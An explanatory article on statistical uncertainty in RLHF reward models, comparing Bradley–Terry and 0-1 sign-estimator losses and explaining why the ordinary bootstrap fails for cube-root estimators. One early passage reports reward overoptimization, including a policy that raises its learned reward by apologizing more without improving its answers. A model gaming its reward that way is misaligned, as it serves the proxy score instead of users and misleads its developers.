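# Quantifying uncertainty in reward models trained with non-smooth objectives

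## Reward models, their losses and their error bars

A reward model is a function that scores a language model's responses so that better responses score higher. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and look for a function whose scores agree with those choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

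Any such function is estimated from a limited number of choices, and another batch of choices would have given somewhat different scores. Quantifying uncertainty means estimating how much the results would vary, by putting an error bar on a weight, a score, or the gap between two scores. Textbook statistical methods can do this for the usual training objective. It is much harder for objectives that count only whether the reward model predicts each comparison correctly. Such an objective stays constant as the model's weights change gradually, then jumps when a prediction flips, and the textbook methods do not allow for jumps.

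### From comparisons to a reward

One item of comparison data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, but nobody records by how much. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers can collect these labels in large numbers.

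To score a response, the reward model first needs it in numerical form. A language model converts a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers, the features φ(x, y): 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2, 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

where θ is the list of weights. In practice developers often retrain the whole network together with the weights. Most of the exact statistical results hold the features fixed and treat only θ as unknown.

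The standard way to find θ assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response A to response B is σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t is A's reward minus B's. Under this model, annotators choose A 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. For a recorded comparison, let the margin m be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other one, so that m is positive when the reward model ranks the pair as the annotator did. The Bradley–Terry loss of the comparison is log(1 + e^(−m)), and training minimizes its average over the data. With a linear reward, this is logistic regression on feature differences. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, because both depend only on reward differences.

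The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the size of each margin as well as its sign. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that later training only needs the reward model to rank responses correctly. The 0-1 loss applies this idea most literally, since it is 1 for a wrongly predicted comparison and 0 for a correct one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose this loss to remove a bias that the Bradley–Terry loss has when annotators differ. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no prediction, so the 0-1 loss can determine only the direction of the weight vector θ, not its length.

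### Training a policy on the reward

A language model assigns a probability to every response it might give to a prompt. Seen this way it is a policy, π(y | x). Developers start from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood after imitating human-written examples, and look for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term penalises π for differing from the reference policy π₀. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π₀. τ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

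This problem has the exact solution π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). With τ = 1, a reward advantage of 2 multiplies a response's odds against another by about 7.4. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. Since the developer has to choose τ anyway, a reward model that gets the direction right but not the scale can still be useful.

Real systems approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling, an alternative that takes less compute, draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The conventional formula for its divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 8 for N = 8,192.

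The penalty matters because the learned reward is an estimate, and a policy can exploit its errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained on it can raise its score by apologizing more, even if its answers don't improve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton named the general effect overoptimization, which begins when further increases in the learned reward lower the true reward. To avoid the expense of human judges, they measured it using a fixed "gold" reward model instead.

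A reward model that is accurate on held-out comparisons can still misjudge the responses a policy produces during training. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less like those used to fit the reward model as training goes on. Because the policy is optimized for high scores, it drifts towards responses whose scores are too high. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that a small average error can in this way become a large loss for the finished policy.

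More comparisons help, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study an idealized case in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. After n comparisons, and within a divergence budget K, no policy can gain more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pn)})

over the reference policy, where p is the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. The bound holds however one fits the reward, so no choice of loss gets round it. Once K exceeds roughly log(pn), further optimization has nothing left to gain and may do harm.

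Assuming independent rewards is pessimistic, because a comparison then gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a linear reward generalizes through its features. But the slow growth also appeared in experiments with real models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of them. For the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the best attainable gold reward followed √(log n) closely (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in n fitted badly (0.571). A fit on log n was almost as good (0.990), so for that model the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for √(log n) specifically.

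### Sampling error, intervals and the bootstrap

All the losses above give estimators of the same form. Each comparison contributes a number that depends on θ, such as the negative of its loss, and the estimate θ̂ is the θ that maximizes the average of these numbers over the n comparisons. With unlimited comparisons from the same source, the average would converge to its expected value, and the maximizer would be some fixed θ₀. The sampling error is θ̂ − θ₀.

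For smooth objectives, this error shrinks at the root-n rate, n^(−1/2), so four times the data halves it. As n grows, the distribution of √n times the error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix V = H⁻¹JH⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the average loss at θ₀ and J is the variance of the slope of a single comparison's loss there. The covariance matrix of θ̂ is therefore approximately V/n. This estimate varies less when the average loss is more sharply curved and more when the slopes are noisier. When the Bradley–Terry model is true, J equals H for its loss, so V = H⁻¹.

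A Wald interval turns this into an error bar: the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, for a level of 95%. For two responses with feature difference z, the interval for their reward difference is

θ̂ · z ± 1.96 · √(zᵀVz / n)

with V computed from the data. If the interval excludes zero, the data settle which response ranks higher, at that level of confidence.

Researchers judge a confidence interval by its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. Measuring coverage requires knowing the true value, so they use simulations. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, averaged over 2,000 simulated trials and found that their 95% intervals for the model's parameters covered the true values 95.8% of the time at n = 200, 94.8% at 400 and 95.2% at 600. The average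 interval length fell from 2.55 to 1.26 as n grew. Length matters because an interval can have high coverage but be too wide to be useful. The simulated annotators followed the same model that the researchers fitted, so these results confirm the calculation but don't show how well the model describes people.

The ordinary bootstrap replaces the formula for V with computation:

1. Fit the model to the n comparisons to obtain θ̂.
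2. Draw n comparisons from the dataset at random, with replacement. Some will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Fit the model to this new sample to obtain θ̂*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000, and record each difference θ̂* − θ̂.

The dataset stands in for the population, and the recorded differences stand in for the unknown error θ̂ − θ₀. If a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences for one weight, the 95% interval for that weight runs from θ̂ − b to θ̂ − a. This method gives wrong intervals for the 0-1 loss, however large the sample, even though it looks as if it should work for any loss.

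### Kinks and jumps

Non-smooth losses can have kinks or jumps, and only one of these causes this trouble. At a kink, the slope of the loss changes abruptly but its value does not. The absolute value has a kink, and so does the hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − m), which falls in a straight line until the margin m reaches 1 and is flat from there on. The 0-1 loss has a jump, where the value itself changes abruptly.

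| Loss | m = 2 | m = 0.1 | m = −0.1 | m = −2 | Usual size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry (smooth) | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 2.13 | n^(−1/2) |
| Hinge (kink) | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3 | n^(−1/2) |
| 0-1 (jump) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | n^(−1/3) |

Kinks in the loss are mostly harmless because averaging smooths them out. *Asymptotic distribution and sparsistency for l1-penalized parametric M-estimators* (Rocha, Wang and Yu, 2009) extends a result of Pollard's on absolute error. It shows that estimates from a convex loss keep the root-n rate and the normal limit if the loss's expected value is twice differentiable and well curved at the optimum, and if almost no data points sit exactly on a kink there. The hinge loss meets these conditions under mild assumptions about the data. The curvature of its expected value comes entirely from data points near the kink, so the guarantee would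 not hold for data with no such points.

Averaging also smooths the 0-1 loss, and its expected value can be just as well curved, but the noise in loss differences shrinks more slowly as θ approaches θ₀. At a small distance δ from θ₀, the expected loss is higher by an amount of order δ², so the fit can land there only if chance differences in the sample offset this increase. With a kinked loss, moving by δ changes each comparison's loss by at most a multiple of δ, so the chance difference in the average is of order δ/√n, which matches δ² when δ is about n^(−1/2). With the 0-1 loss, the same move changes the loss for only a share of comparisons proportional to δ, but each of those losses changes by a full unit. The variance per comparison is then of order δ instead of δ², so the chance difference is of order √(δ/n), which matches δ² when δ is about n^(−1/3).

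At this cube-root rate, halving the error takes eight times as much data. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million divides the error by 10, compared with about 32 at a root-n rate.

The limiting distribution is also no longer normal. *Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) shows that the scaled error instead behaves like the location of the highest point of a random curve added to a downward parabola. According to *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa, 2017), the random part typically depends on unknown functions, whereas a normal limit requires only a covariance matrix. There is therefore no simple counterpart of the Wald interval. From here on, the subject is losses with a jump.

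### What a confidence interval leaves out

"Uncertainty" about a reward model can mean three different things. One is sampling error, the gap between θ̂ and θ₀, which disappears as data accumulate.

Collecting more comparisons does not remove disagreement among annotators. If 60% of people prefer a cautious answer and 40% a blunt one, a million comparisons will estimate the 60% very precisely, but people will still be split. How to handle the split depends on the aim. As Liu, Shi and Sun note, one might want the average preference, a subgroup's preference, or a separate reward for each person, and one has to choose before computing any error bar.

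Error from a wrong model is the gap between θ₀ and what one hoped to learn. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no reward reproduces the true choice probabilities, the Bradley–Terry fit converges to the closest probabilities that a reward can produce, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by two to one. If the three pairs are equally common, the fit gives all three responses the same score. If A and B are compared more often than the other pairs, A gets the highest score, even though most people prefer C to A.

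A confidence interval measures only sampling error. With each new comparison, the interval in this example would narrow around a reward difference of zero, or around a lead for A, and look more authoritative. Richer models account for a little more of how annotators differ. Liu, Lu and Sun let annotators vary in how reliably they follow a shared reward, and widen their intervals because that reliability must be estimated, but their model does not cover annotators who want different things.

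Under the Bradley–Terry loss, disagreement of that kind causes model error. In the set-up of Aouad and colleagues, every annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model with personal weights, and the aim is to learn the population's average weights. The choice probabilities in the data are then averages of many different logistic curves, and such an average is generally not the logistic curve given by the average weights. The fit therefore converges to something other than the average weights, and the coverage of its intervals for them can fall towards zero as n grows.

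## The sign estimator: training a reward model on right or wrong

For one kind of data, a short calculation shows what the Bradley–Terry fit converges to when annotators want different things. Let annotator i have weights θᵢ, let θ̄ be the average of these weights over the population, and let z be the difference between the features of a pair's two responses. Assume that z follows a standard normal distribution. With unlimited data, the fitted weights θ_BT satisfy

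average of z σ(z · θ_BT) = average of z σ(z · θᵢ)

where the average on the right runs over annotators as well as pairs. Stein's lemma, an identity for normal variables, converts an average of z times a function into the average slope of that function. The condition becomes

w(θ_BT) θ_BT = average of w(θᵢ) θᵢ

Here w(θ) is the average of σ′(z · θ) over pairs, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. That slope is 0.25 at zero and falls on both sides, so w(θ) gets smaller as the weight vector gets longer. An annotator with a long weight vector has firm preferences and would make nearly the same choices every time. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore points along a weighted mean of the annotators' weight vectors in which annotators with firm preferences count less than those whose choices are nearly random. Aouad and colleagues set out to remove this bias.

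One of their examples has two features and two equally common types of annotator, with weights (2, −1) and (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), so the second feature should not matter on average. But w is about 0.141 for the first type and 0.207 for the second, so the fit points along (0.282, 0.065), 13 degrees away from the average. More data will not remove this gap. With normally distributed features, two directions 13 degrees apart rank about 7% of pairs differently.

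The error arises because the annotators who care most about the first feature also dislike the second. The Bradley–Terry fit would give the right direction if annotators' weights were normally distributed and their variation along θ̄ were uncorrelated with their variation across it, but there is no reason to expect real annotators to meet these conditions.

The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same distortion in terms of a voting rule. If the reward can take any value for each response, and both responses in a pair come from the same source, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. An annotator who would gain a great deal from a response can give it only one win per comparison, so the rule favours responses that many people find acceptable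 over responses that some people need badly.

### Counting mistakes

The sign estimator keeps the pooled data and the single reward model, and changes only the loss. It is the unit-length weight vector with the lowest average 0-1 loss on the comparisons. It estimates the direction of θ̄, which is enough for a linear reward. For non-linear rewards, learning the order of responses may not be enough, because two rewards can order all responses the same way but space them differently, and a policy trained with a divergence penalty depends on the spacing.

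The method rests on symmetric heterogeneity. Write each annotator's weights as θᵢ = θ̄ + ε, and assume that a deviation ε is exactly as common as the opposite deviation −ε. Take any pair, and let a = z · θ̄ be the difference in mean utility between its two responses and e = z · ε the personal deviation from it. The share of choices that go to the first response is the average of σ(a + e). Since e and −e are equally common, this equals

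average of ½ [σ(a + e) + σ(a − e)]

Suppose a is positive. The logistic curve is increasing, so σ(a + e) exceeds σ(e) and σ(a − e) exceeds σ(−e). Since σ(e) and σ(−e) add up to 1, the bracket is greater than 1 and the share is greater than one half. If a is negative, the inequalities reverse and the share is less than one half. In each pair, the majority therefore chooses the response with the higher mean utility.

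The direction θ̄ therefore minimizes the expected 0-1 loss, because it predicts the majority choice on every pair, which gives the fewest mistakes. It is the unique minimizer only if the data contain pairs on which θ̄ and nearby directions make different predictions. To ensure this, Aouad and colleagues assume that feature differences have a continuous distribution whose density stays above some positive level around zero.

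In the example with weights (2, −1) and (0, 1), the deviations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so symmetry holds and the sign estimator converges to (1, 0). The proof relies only on the logistic curve being increasing and symmetric, so the result also holds if annotators' errors follow another curve with those properties. It also requires annotators' opinions to be independent of which pairs they label. If doctors labelled all the medical questions, for example, the majority view on those questions would be that of doctors, not of all annotators.

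### Manski's maximum score

Farias (2026), in *Preference Modeling for LLM Alignment under Heterogeneity*, calls the sign estimator a "potentially surprising repurposing" of the maximum score estimator, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1975 to study choices between two options, such as driving to work or taking the bus. In Manski's model, a person takes the first option when x · β + u is positive, where x is what the economist observes about the person and the options, and u is everything else. The usual approach assumes a specific distribution for u, and assuming a logistic distribution gives logistic regression. Manski assumed only that the median of u is zero for every value of x. Under this assumption, most people with a given x choose the first option exactly when x · β is positive. The estimator is the β with the highest "score", the number of choices it predicts correctly.

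For reward models, x is the feature difference z, and u combines the personal deviation z · ε with the randomness in each annotator's choices. The spread of u changes from pair to pair, which is enough to bias logistic regression but not maximum score. Symmetric heterogeneity guarantees both that u has a median of zero and that the weights behind the majority choices are the average weights. Manski's zero-median assumption alone would not guarantee the second, because a population's median can lie far from its mean.

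In *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, Horowitz and Lee (2025) study the case in which x has no continuous distribution and takes only discrete values. The data then determine a range of parameter values rather than a single one. This applies to a preference dataset with a fixed list of pairs. One can rotate θ slightly without changing any prediction on the list, and collecting more labels on the same pairs would not narrow the range. Horowitz and Lee give conditions under which the rule with the best worst-case performance leaves some cases unclassified or classifies them at random.

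### When the majority is wrong on average

Symmetry is a substantive claim about people, and another example from the sign estimator paper shows how it can fail. Suppose that 70% of users would gain 1 from a certain response compared with its alternative, and 30% would lose 3. The mean utility difference is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2

so on average users are better off without it. The share of choices in its favour is

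0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

About 53% of choices therefore favour a response that lowers average utility. The Bradley–Terry fit gives a reward difference of +0.10 from this share, when it should be negative.

Aouad and colleagues use this case against the Bradley–Terry loss, but the sign estimator gets it wrong too, because it follows the majority, who want the response. The deviations from the mean are far from symmetric, at +1.2 for most users and −2.8 for the rest. Cases where a minority has a great deal at stake are fairly ordinary for a language model. For example, most users might mildly enjoy a joke that a few find deeply hurtful.

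No other loss would fix this. If everyone gained 0.10 from the response, the mean would be positive but the choices would still split at 52.6%, so choices on this pair alone cannot distinguish the two populations. More pairs and a richer policy do not remove the difficulty in general. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage as the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the trained policy. Farias cites earlier work proving that recovering the average utility is impossible in the worst case. Assuming symmetry makes recovery possible, so the case for the sign estimator depends on how well that assumption is justified.

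### Why the error shrinks so slowly

The cube-root rate generally comes from balancing a quadratic loss against noise that shrinks slowly. For the sign estimator, looking at which pairs matter shows where both come from.

A candidate direction θ at a small angle α from the direction of θ̄ gives the same prediction as θ̄ on most pairs. The predictions differ only when the feature difference z falls in the thin wedge between the planes where θ and θ̄ switch their predictions. The share of pairs in this wedge is proportional to α. These pairs lie near the plane where the mean utility difference is zero, so the majority's lead over the minority is also of order α. Choosing θ instead of θ̄ means predicting the minority choice on these pairs, which adds an expected loss of order α on each. The expected loss over all pairs therefore rises by order α².

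The noise also comes entirely from the wedge. About nα of the n comparisons fall there, so the noise is of order √(α/n), which matches the expected loss in accuracy when α is about n^(−1/3). Only close comparisons carry information about the exact direction. As the candidate approaches the true direction, fewer of them remain in the wedge, and each is closer to a coin toss.

With d features there are many directions in which to go wrong, and the estimator picks the luckiest. The largest fluctuation among all directions within angle α is of order √((d − 1)α/n), which replaces n by n/(d − 1) in the result. The formal theorem in *The Sign Estimator* states that, for large enough n, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

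α ≤ (K/C₀)^(2/3) · ((d − 1 + L)/n)^(1/3) + √(L/n), where L = log(log(n)/δ)

K measures the noise, and C₀ measures how sharply the expected loss rises with the angle. Neither depends on n or δ, but both depend on d, so the bound can grow with the number of features faster than its explicit dependence on d suggests. Methods that try to learn the full distribution of annotators' weights typically have rates whose exponent gets worse as d grows. The sign estimator avoids this by estimating the average directly.

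At n = 200,000, n^(−1/2) is 0.0022 and n^(−1/3) is 0.017, nearly eight times larger. As angles in radians, these are 0.13 and 1.0 degrees, but they don't account for the number of features. With the 2,880 features in the paper's own experiment, the cube-root term becomes (2,879/200,000)^(1/3) = 0.24, or 14 degrees, and the root-n term becomes 7 degrees, before multiplying by the constants. This reduces the smooth loss's advantage to a factor of two, but makes both errors large. Whether to accept the slower rate depends on how the bias of the Bradley–Terry fit compares with several degrees of extra sampling error. When there are few comparisons, the biased method may well be closer to the truth.

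The constant C₀ requires two further assumptions, that feature differences are bounded and that in every direction some fixed share of annotators hold views near the average. The second assumption rules out complete polarization. If half the annotators value the first response in a pair 5 more than average and the other half value it 5 less, then near a tie the majority's lead grows 38 times more slowly with mean utility than it would if everyone agreed. The data needed to keep the same bound grows with the square of this factor, so symmetry can hold perfectly in such a population and still be of little practical use.

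A developer cannot turn the theorem into an error bar, because C₀ depends on three unknowns: the length of θ̄, the density of feature differences near zero and the spread of opinion. The bound shows how fast the error shrinks, but constructing a confidence interval requires knowing the error's size. That takes either the estimator's limit distribution or a method that works without it.

### The test on simulated annotators

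Measuring the error in an estimate of θ̄ requires knowing θ̄, so Aouad and colleagues built a population whose average they could compute. They selected 200 "digital twins", which are profiles of real Americans based on about 500 survey questions each. For every profile and each of 43,834 pairs of conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they gave GPT-4o-mini the profile, asked which conversation that person would find more helpful, and recorded the model's probability for each answer. In one conversation about an unkind boss, one twin chose the longer and more inquisitive reply with probability 0.85, while another was indifferent.

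They then fitted one linear reward to each persona's probabilities, using 2,880 features from the last hidden layer of the open model gpt-oss-20b, and treated the average of the 200 weight vectors as the truth. They drew simulated users and labels from the 200 vectors, trained one reward model with each loss, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Finding the exact minimum of the 0-1 loss is computationally intractable in general, so they replaced the loss's jump with a sigmoid and made it steadily steeper during training.

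The Bradley–Terry fit ended up 63.2 degrees from the true average direction and the sign estimator 41.6 degrees. They disagreed with the true average's ranking on 11.6% and 8.2% of pairs respectively, a reduction of 29%. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the spread of the personas' weights around their average artificially enlarged:

| Variance of annotators' weights | Angle, Bradley–Terry | Angle, sign estimator | Disagreement, Bradley–Terry | Disagreement, sign estimator |
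|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

An error of 41.6 degrees is large for an estimated direction. If features were spread evenly in all directions, it would mean ranking 23% of pairs wrongly. The actual disagreement rate is only 8.2%, presumably because real features vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and an error along a direction in which responses barely differ changes few rankings. For someone who wants to rank responses, the disagreement rate is more useful than the angle.

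The cause of the improvement is less clear from the table. If the gap between the two methods came from disagreement among annotators, it should widen considerably as that disagreement grows. The gap in wrongly ranked pairs does widen, from 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points, but the angular gap grows only from 22 to 25 degrees while the variance rises twelvefold. This suggests that much of the 22 degrees has another source. After tuning, the learning rates of the two fits differed by a factor of 100, which could matter by itself in a problem with so many features. A run in which all annotators shared the same weights would help settle this, since the Bradley–Terry loss has no bias in that case and the sign estimator should do worse.

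The amount of data is also uncertain. In the set-up, 4,000 simulated users label five pairs each, which makes 20,000 comparisons, but the headline result is for n = 200,000. With 20,000 comparisons, the cube-root term above would be 30 degrees instead of 14.

Another comparison tested the sign estimator against a method that also uses information about which labels came from the same user. That method sorts users into K groups and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each. It improved on the single Bradley–Terry fit with two groups, but did worse with three or five than with two, perhaps because each group had too little data. The sign estimator outperformed it in every case, even though it doesn't use information about who gave which label.

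The ICML 2026 version adds datasets of real human feedback. On these too, Aouad and colleagues report that the sign estimator predicts people's preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model groups of users. This is evidence that the loss works outside simulations, but it is weaker evidence for the claim about average utility. Nobody knows the average utility of real annotators, so a test on real data can only compare predictions with choices, which the 0-1 loss is designed to match. In a population like the one where 70% gain and 30% lose, a reward model could predict the majority's choice perfectly and still prefer the response with lower average utility.

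### Error from asymmetry

Without symmetric heterogeneity, the direction that minimizes the expected 0-1 loss generally differs from the direction of θ̄, so a confidence interval for the sign estimator shrinks around the wrong direction as the sample grows.

The two-type population shows how quickly this happens. The simplest reward model for a single pair predicts which response is better, and its uncertainty is the uncertainty in the observed share of choices. With a true share of 52.6%, a typical 95% interval excludes 50% after about 1,400 comparisons. From then on, the data support ranking the first response higher at the conventional 95% confidence level, even though its mean utility is 0.2 lower. After 100,000 comparisons, the interval runs from about 52.3% to 52.9%, and nothing in it indicates a problem.

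Comparison data can sometimes refute symmetry. If symmetry holds, the majority always prefers the response with the higher mean utility, so majorities cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A clear cycle in well-estimated majorities would therefore rule symmetry out. The absence of cycles proves little, because a population with an intense minority need not produce any. Symmetry also implies that the response with the highest mean utility wins a majority against every rival. This helps to explain Farias's claim that the estimator recovers the solution of Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

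Recording how long annotators take could help more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes this, using the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. The evidence drifts at a speed equal to the utility difference, so people with more at stake decide sooner. If one ignores the times, the model's choice probabilities are those of Bradley–Terry. In the two-type example, the users who would lose 3 take on average only about two thirds as long to decide as those who would gain 1, so response times provide information about the strength of preferences that vote counts omit.

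From this model they derive a weight for each response time so that the expected value of the weighted average of the choices (+1 or −1) equals the mean utility difference. This works for any distribution of preferences, symmetric or not, even if each annotator labels only one pair. In simulations, and on data from people choosing between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, an estimator based on choices alone stopped improving at a fixed level of bias, while the one that also used response times matched a version that was given the threshold in advance.

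The method replaces the symmetry assumption with others. It assumes that all annotators share the same threshold, so a hasty annotator would appear to have strong preferences. It also requires separating reading time from deciding time, which is easier when people choose between two sums of money than between two long answers from a language model. And the standard preference datasets do not contain response times, so the method cannot be used on the comparisons developers have already collected.

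## Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Under symmetric heterogeneity, the sign estimator converges to the right direction, but a developer still needs to know how far a given estimate may be from it. The ordinary bootstrap needs no formula for this error, but with the 0-1 loss its intervals miss the true value far too often, even though the refits spread out by roughly the right amount. Collecting more comparisons does not help.

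### The limit distribution

The theory comes from work on the maximum score estimator. Only the direction of the weights matters, so one can fix the first weight at 1, assuming it is positive, and estimate the other weights, θ. Let M_n(θ) be the share of the n comparisons that θ predicts correctly, and M(θ) the share it would predict correctly with unlimited data. The true value θ₀ maximizes M, and the estimate θ̂ maximizes M_n.

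Since the error is of order n^(−1/3), the candidates that matter have the form θ₀ + s·n^(−1/3), where s is the distance from the truth on the scale of a typical error. Their accuracy relative to θ₀, multiplied by n^(2/3), splits into two parts:

n^(2/3) · [M_n(θ₀ + s·n^(−1/3)) − M_n(θ₀)] = Q_n(s) + G_n(s)

Q_n(s) is the left-hand side with M in place of M_n. It is the expected difference in accuracy, so it is the same for every sample. G_n(s) is the remaining chance variation. The scaled error n^(1/3)(θ̂ − θ₀) is the value of s that maximizes Q_n(s) + G_n(s).

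As n grows, Q_n approaches the downward parabola −½ sᵀHs, where H measures how sharply M curves at its peak. G_n approaches a Gaussian process G, a random curve whose heights at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Kim and Pollard proved that the distribution of the scaled error converges to that of

the s that maximizes G(s) − ½ sᵀHs

If θ is a single number, G is a multiple of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, started at zero and run in both directions. For standard Brownian motion W, the location of the peak of W(s) − s² has Chernoff's distribution, with about 95% of its probability between −1 and 1. The scaled error is distributed as (4c/H²)^(1/3) times this location, where c is the share of predictions that flip per unit change in θ near θ₀.

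An error bar therefore requires c and H, even in this simplest case. Both depend on how common exactly tied pairs are under the true weights, and H also depends on how fast the majority's lead grows away from a tie. Hardly any observed pair is exactly tied, so estimating c and H requires averaging over nearly tied pairs and choosing how close to a tie a pair must be to count.

With several weights, the unknown quantity is a whole function. Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2020), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics*, the published version of their 2017 paper, give the covariance of G at two points s and t as

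average of f(x₂) · min(|x₂ · s|, |x₂ · t|)

where x₂ contains the features that θ multiplies, f(x₂) is the density of ties among pairs with those features, and a pair counts as zero if x₂ · s and x₂ · t have opposite signs. The formula measures how many predictions flip on the way to both candidates, since those comparisons contribute the same noise to each. Seijo and Sen, in *Bootstrapping Manski's Maximum Score Estimator*, derive the corresponding limit for a weight vector of length 1. It depends on the density of the features over the entire plane of tied pairs.

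For a reward model with 2,880 features, the covariance matrix of a normal limit has about 4 million distinct entries, but each is an ordinary average that one can estimate from the data. The limit for the 0-1 loss is harder to use because it involves an unknown density on a plane with 2,879 dimensions. Even after estimating that density, one would have to simulate the peak of a random surface over that many dimensions. These difficulties make resampling attractive.

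### What resampling puts in place of the parabola

Let M*_n(θ) be the accuracy of θ on a resample, and θ̂* the value that maximizes it. The same split, now around θ̂, gives

n^(2/3) · [M*_n(θ̂ + s·n^(−1/3)) − M*_n(θ̂)] = Q̂_n(s) + G*_n(s)

The noise term causes no trouble. Under mild conditions, G*_n has the same limit as G_n, so resampling reproduces the chance variation correctly. But the dataset now stands in for the population, which changes the fixed curve to

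Q̂_n(s) = n^(2/3) · [M_n(θ̂ + s·n^(−1/3)) − M_n(θ̂)]

The ordinary bootstrap replaces the population's smooth accuracy curve with the sample's accuracy curve around its peak. That curve steps up or down whenever a prediction flips.

Near θ̂, the curve stays equally rough relative to its height as n grows. The steps average out at any fixed distance from θ̂, but the distance that matters is the size of a typical estimation error, which shrinks with n. Leaving constants aside, a typical error with 1,000 comparisons flips about 100 predictions, and the expected loss and the chance variation are both about 10 correct predictions. With a million comparisons, a typical error flips about 10,000 predictions, and the expected loss and the chance variation are both about 100.

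The 2017 version by Cattaneo and colleagues gives the limit of this curve explicitly. If S is the limit of the scaled error of θ̂, then Q̂_n(s) behaves like

−½ sᵀHs − SᵀHs + G(S + s) − G(S)

Only the first term belongs there. The others come from noise in the original sample, which the bootstrap treats as part of the population, so each refit adds new noise to a curve that already contains the old noise. *Cube Root Asymptotics* covers many estimators besides maximum score. The same explanation applies to another large family, for which *Bootstrap-Assisted Inference for Generalized Grenander-type Estimators* (2023) identifies the failure to reproduce the fixed curve as the only source of the inconsistency.

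### Why a normal limit escapes

With a smooth loss, the bootstrap also replaces the population's curve with the sample's, and yet it works. The difference lies in the shape of the noise. Near the optimum of a smooth loss, the noise is a straight line, G(s) = g·s, with a random slope g. For a single weight, the sum of the parabola and the noise is

−½Hs² + gs = −½H(s − S)² + g²/(2H), where S = g/H

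Adding a straight line to a parabola moves its peak but doesn't change its shape. The sample's curve, measured from its own peak, is therefore −½Hs², the same as the population's. In the longer formula above, the last three terms cancel. Since g is normal, the estimate S = g/H is normal too. The same holds for the hinge loss under the conditions that give it a normal limit.

Brownian motion has no such straight-line approximation. However closely one looks, it remains rough, so no shift of the parabola can absorb it.

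The bootstrap's failure doesn't depend on how fast the error shrinks. Cattaneo and colleagues call the unusual rate a "red herring" and repeat the argument for an arbitrary rate. The sample's curve has the right limiting shape only if the noise is linear in s, and linear Gaussian noise always gives a normal limit. Their argument is heuristic, but it suggests that a non-normal limit is the warning sign. The bootstrap could still work for an estimator with a slow rate and a normal limit.

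### Proofs, and a disputed rescue

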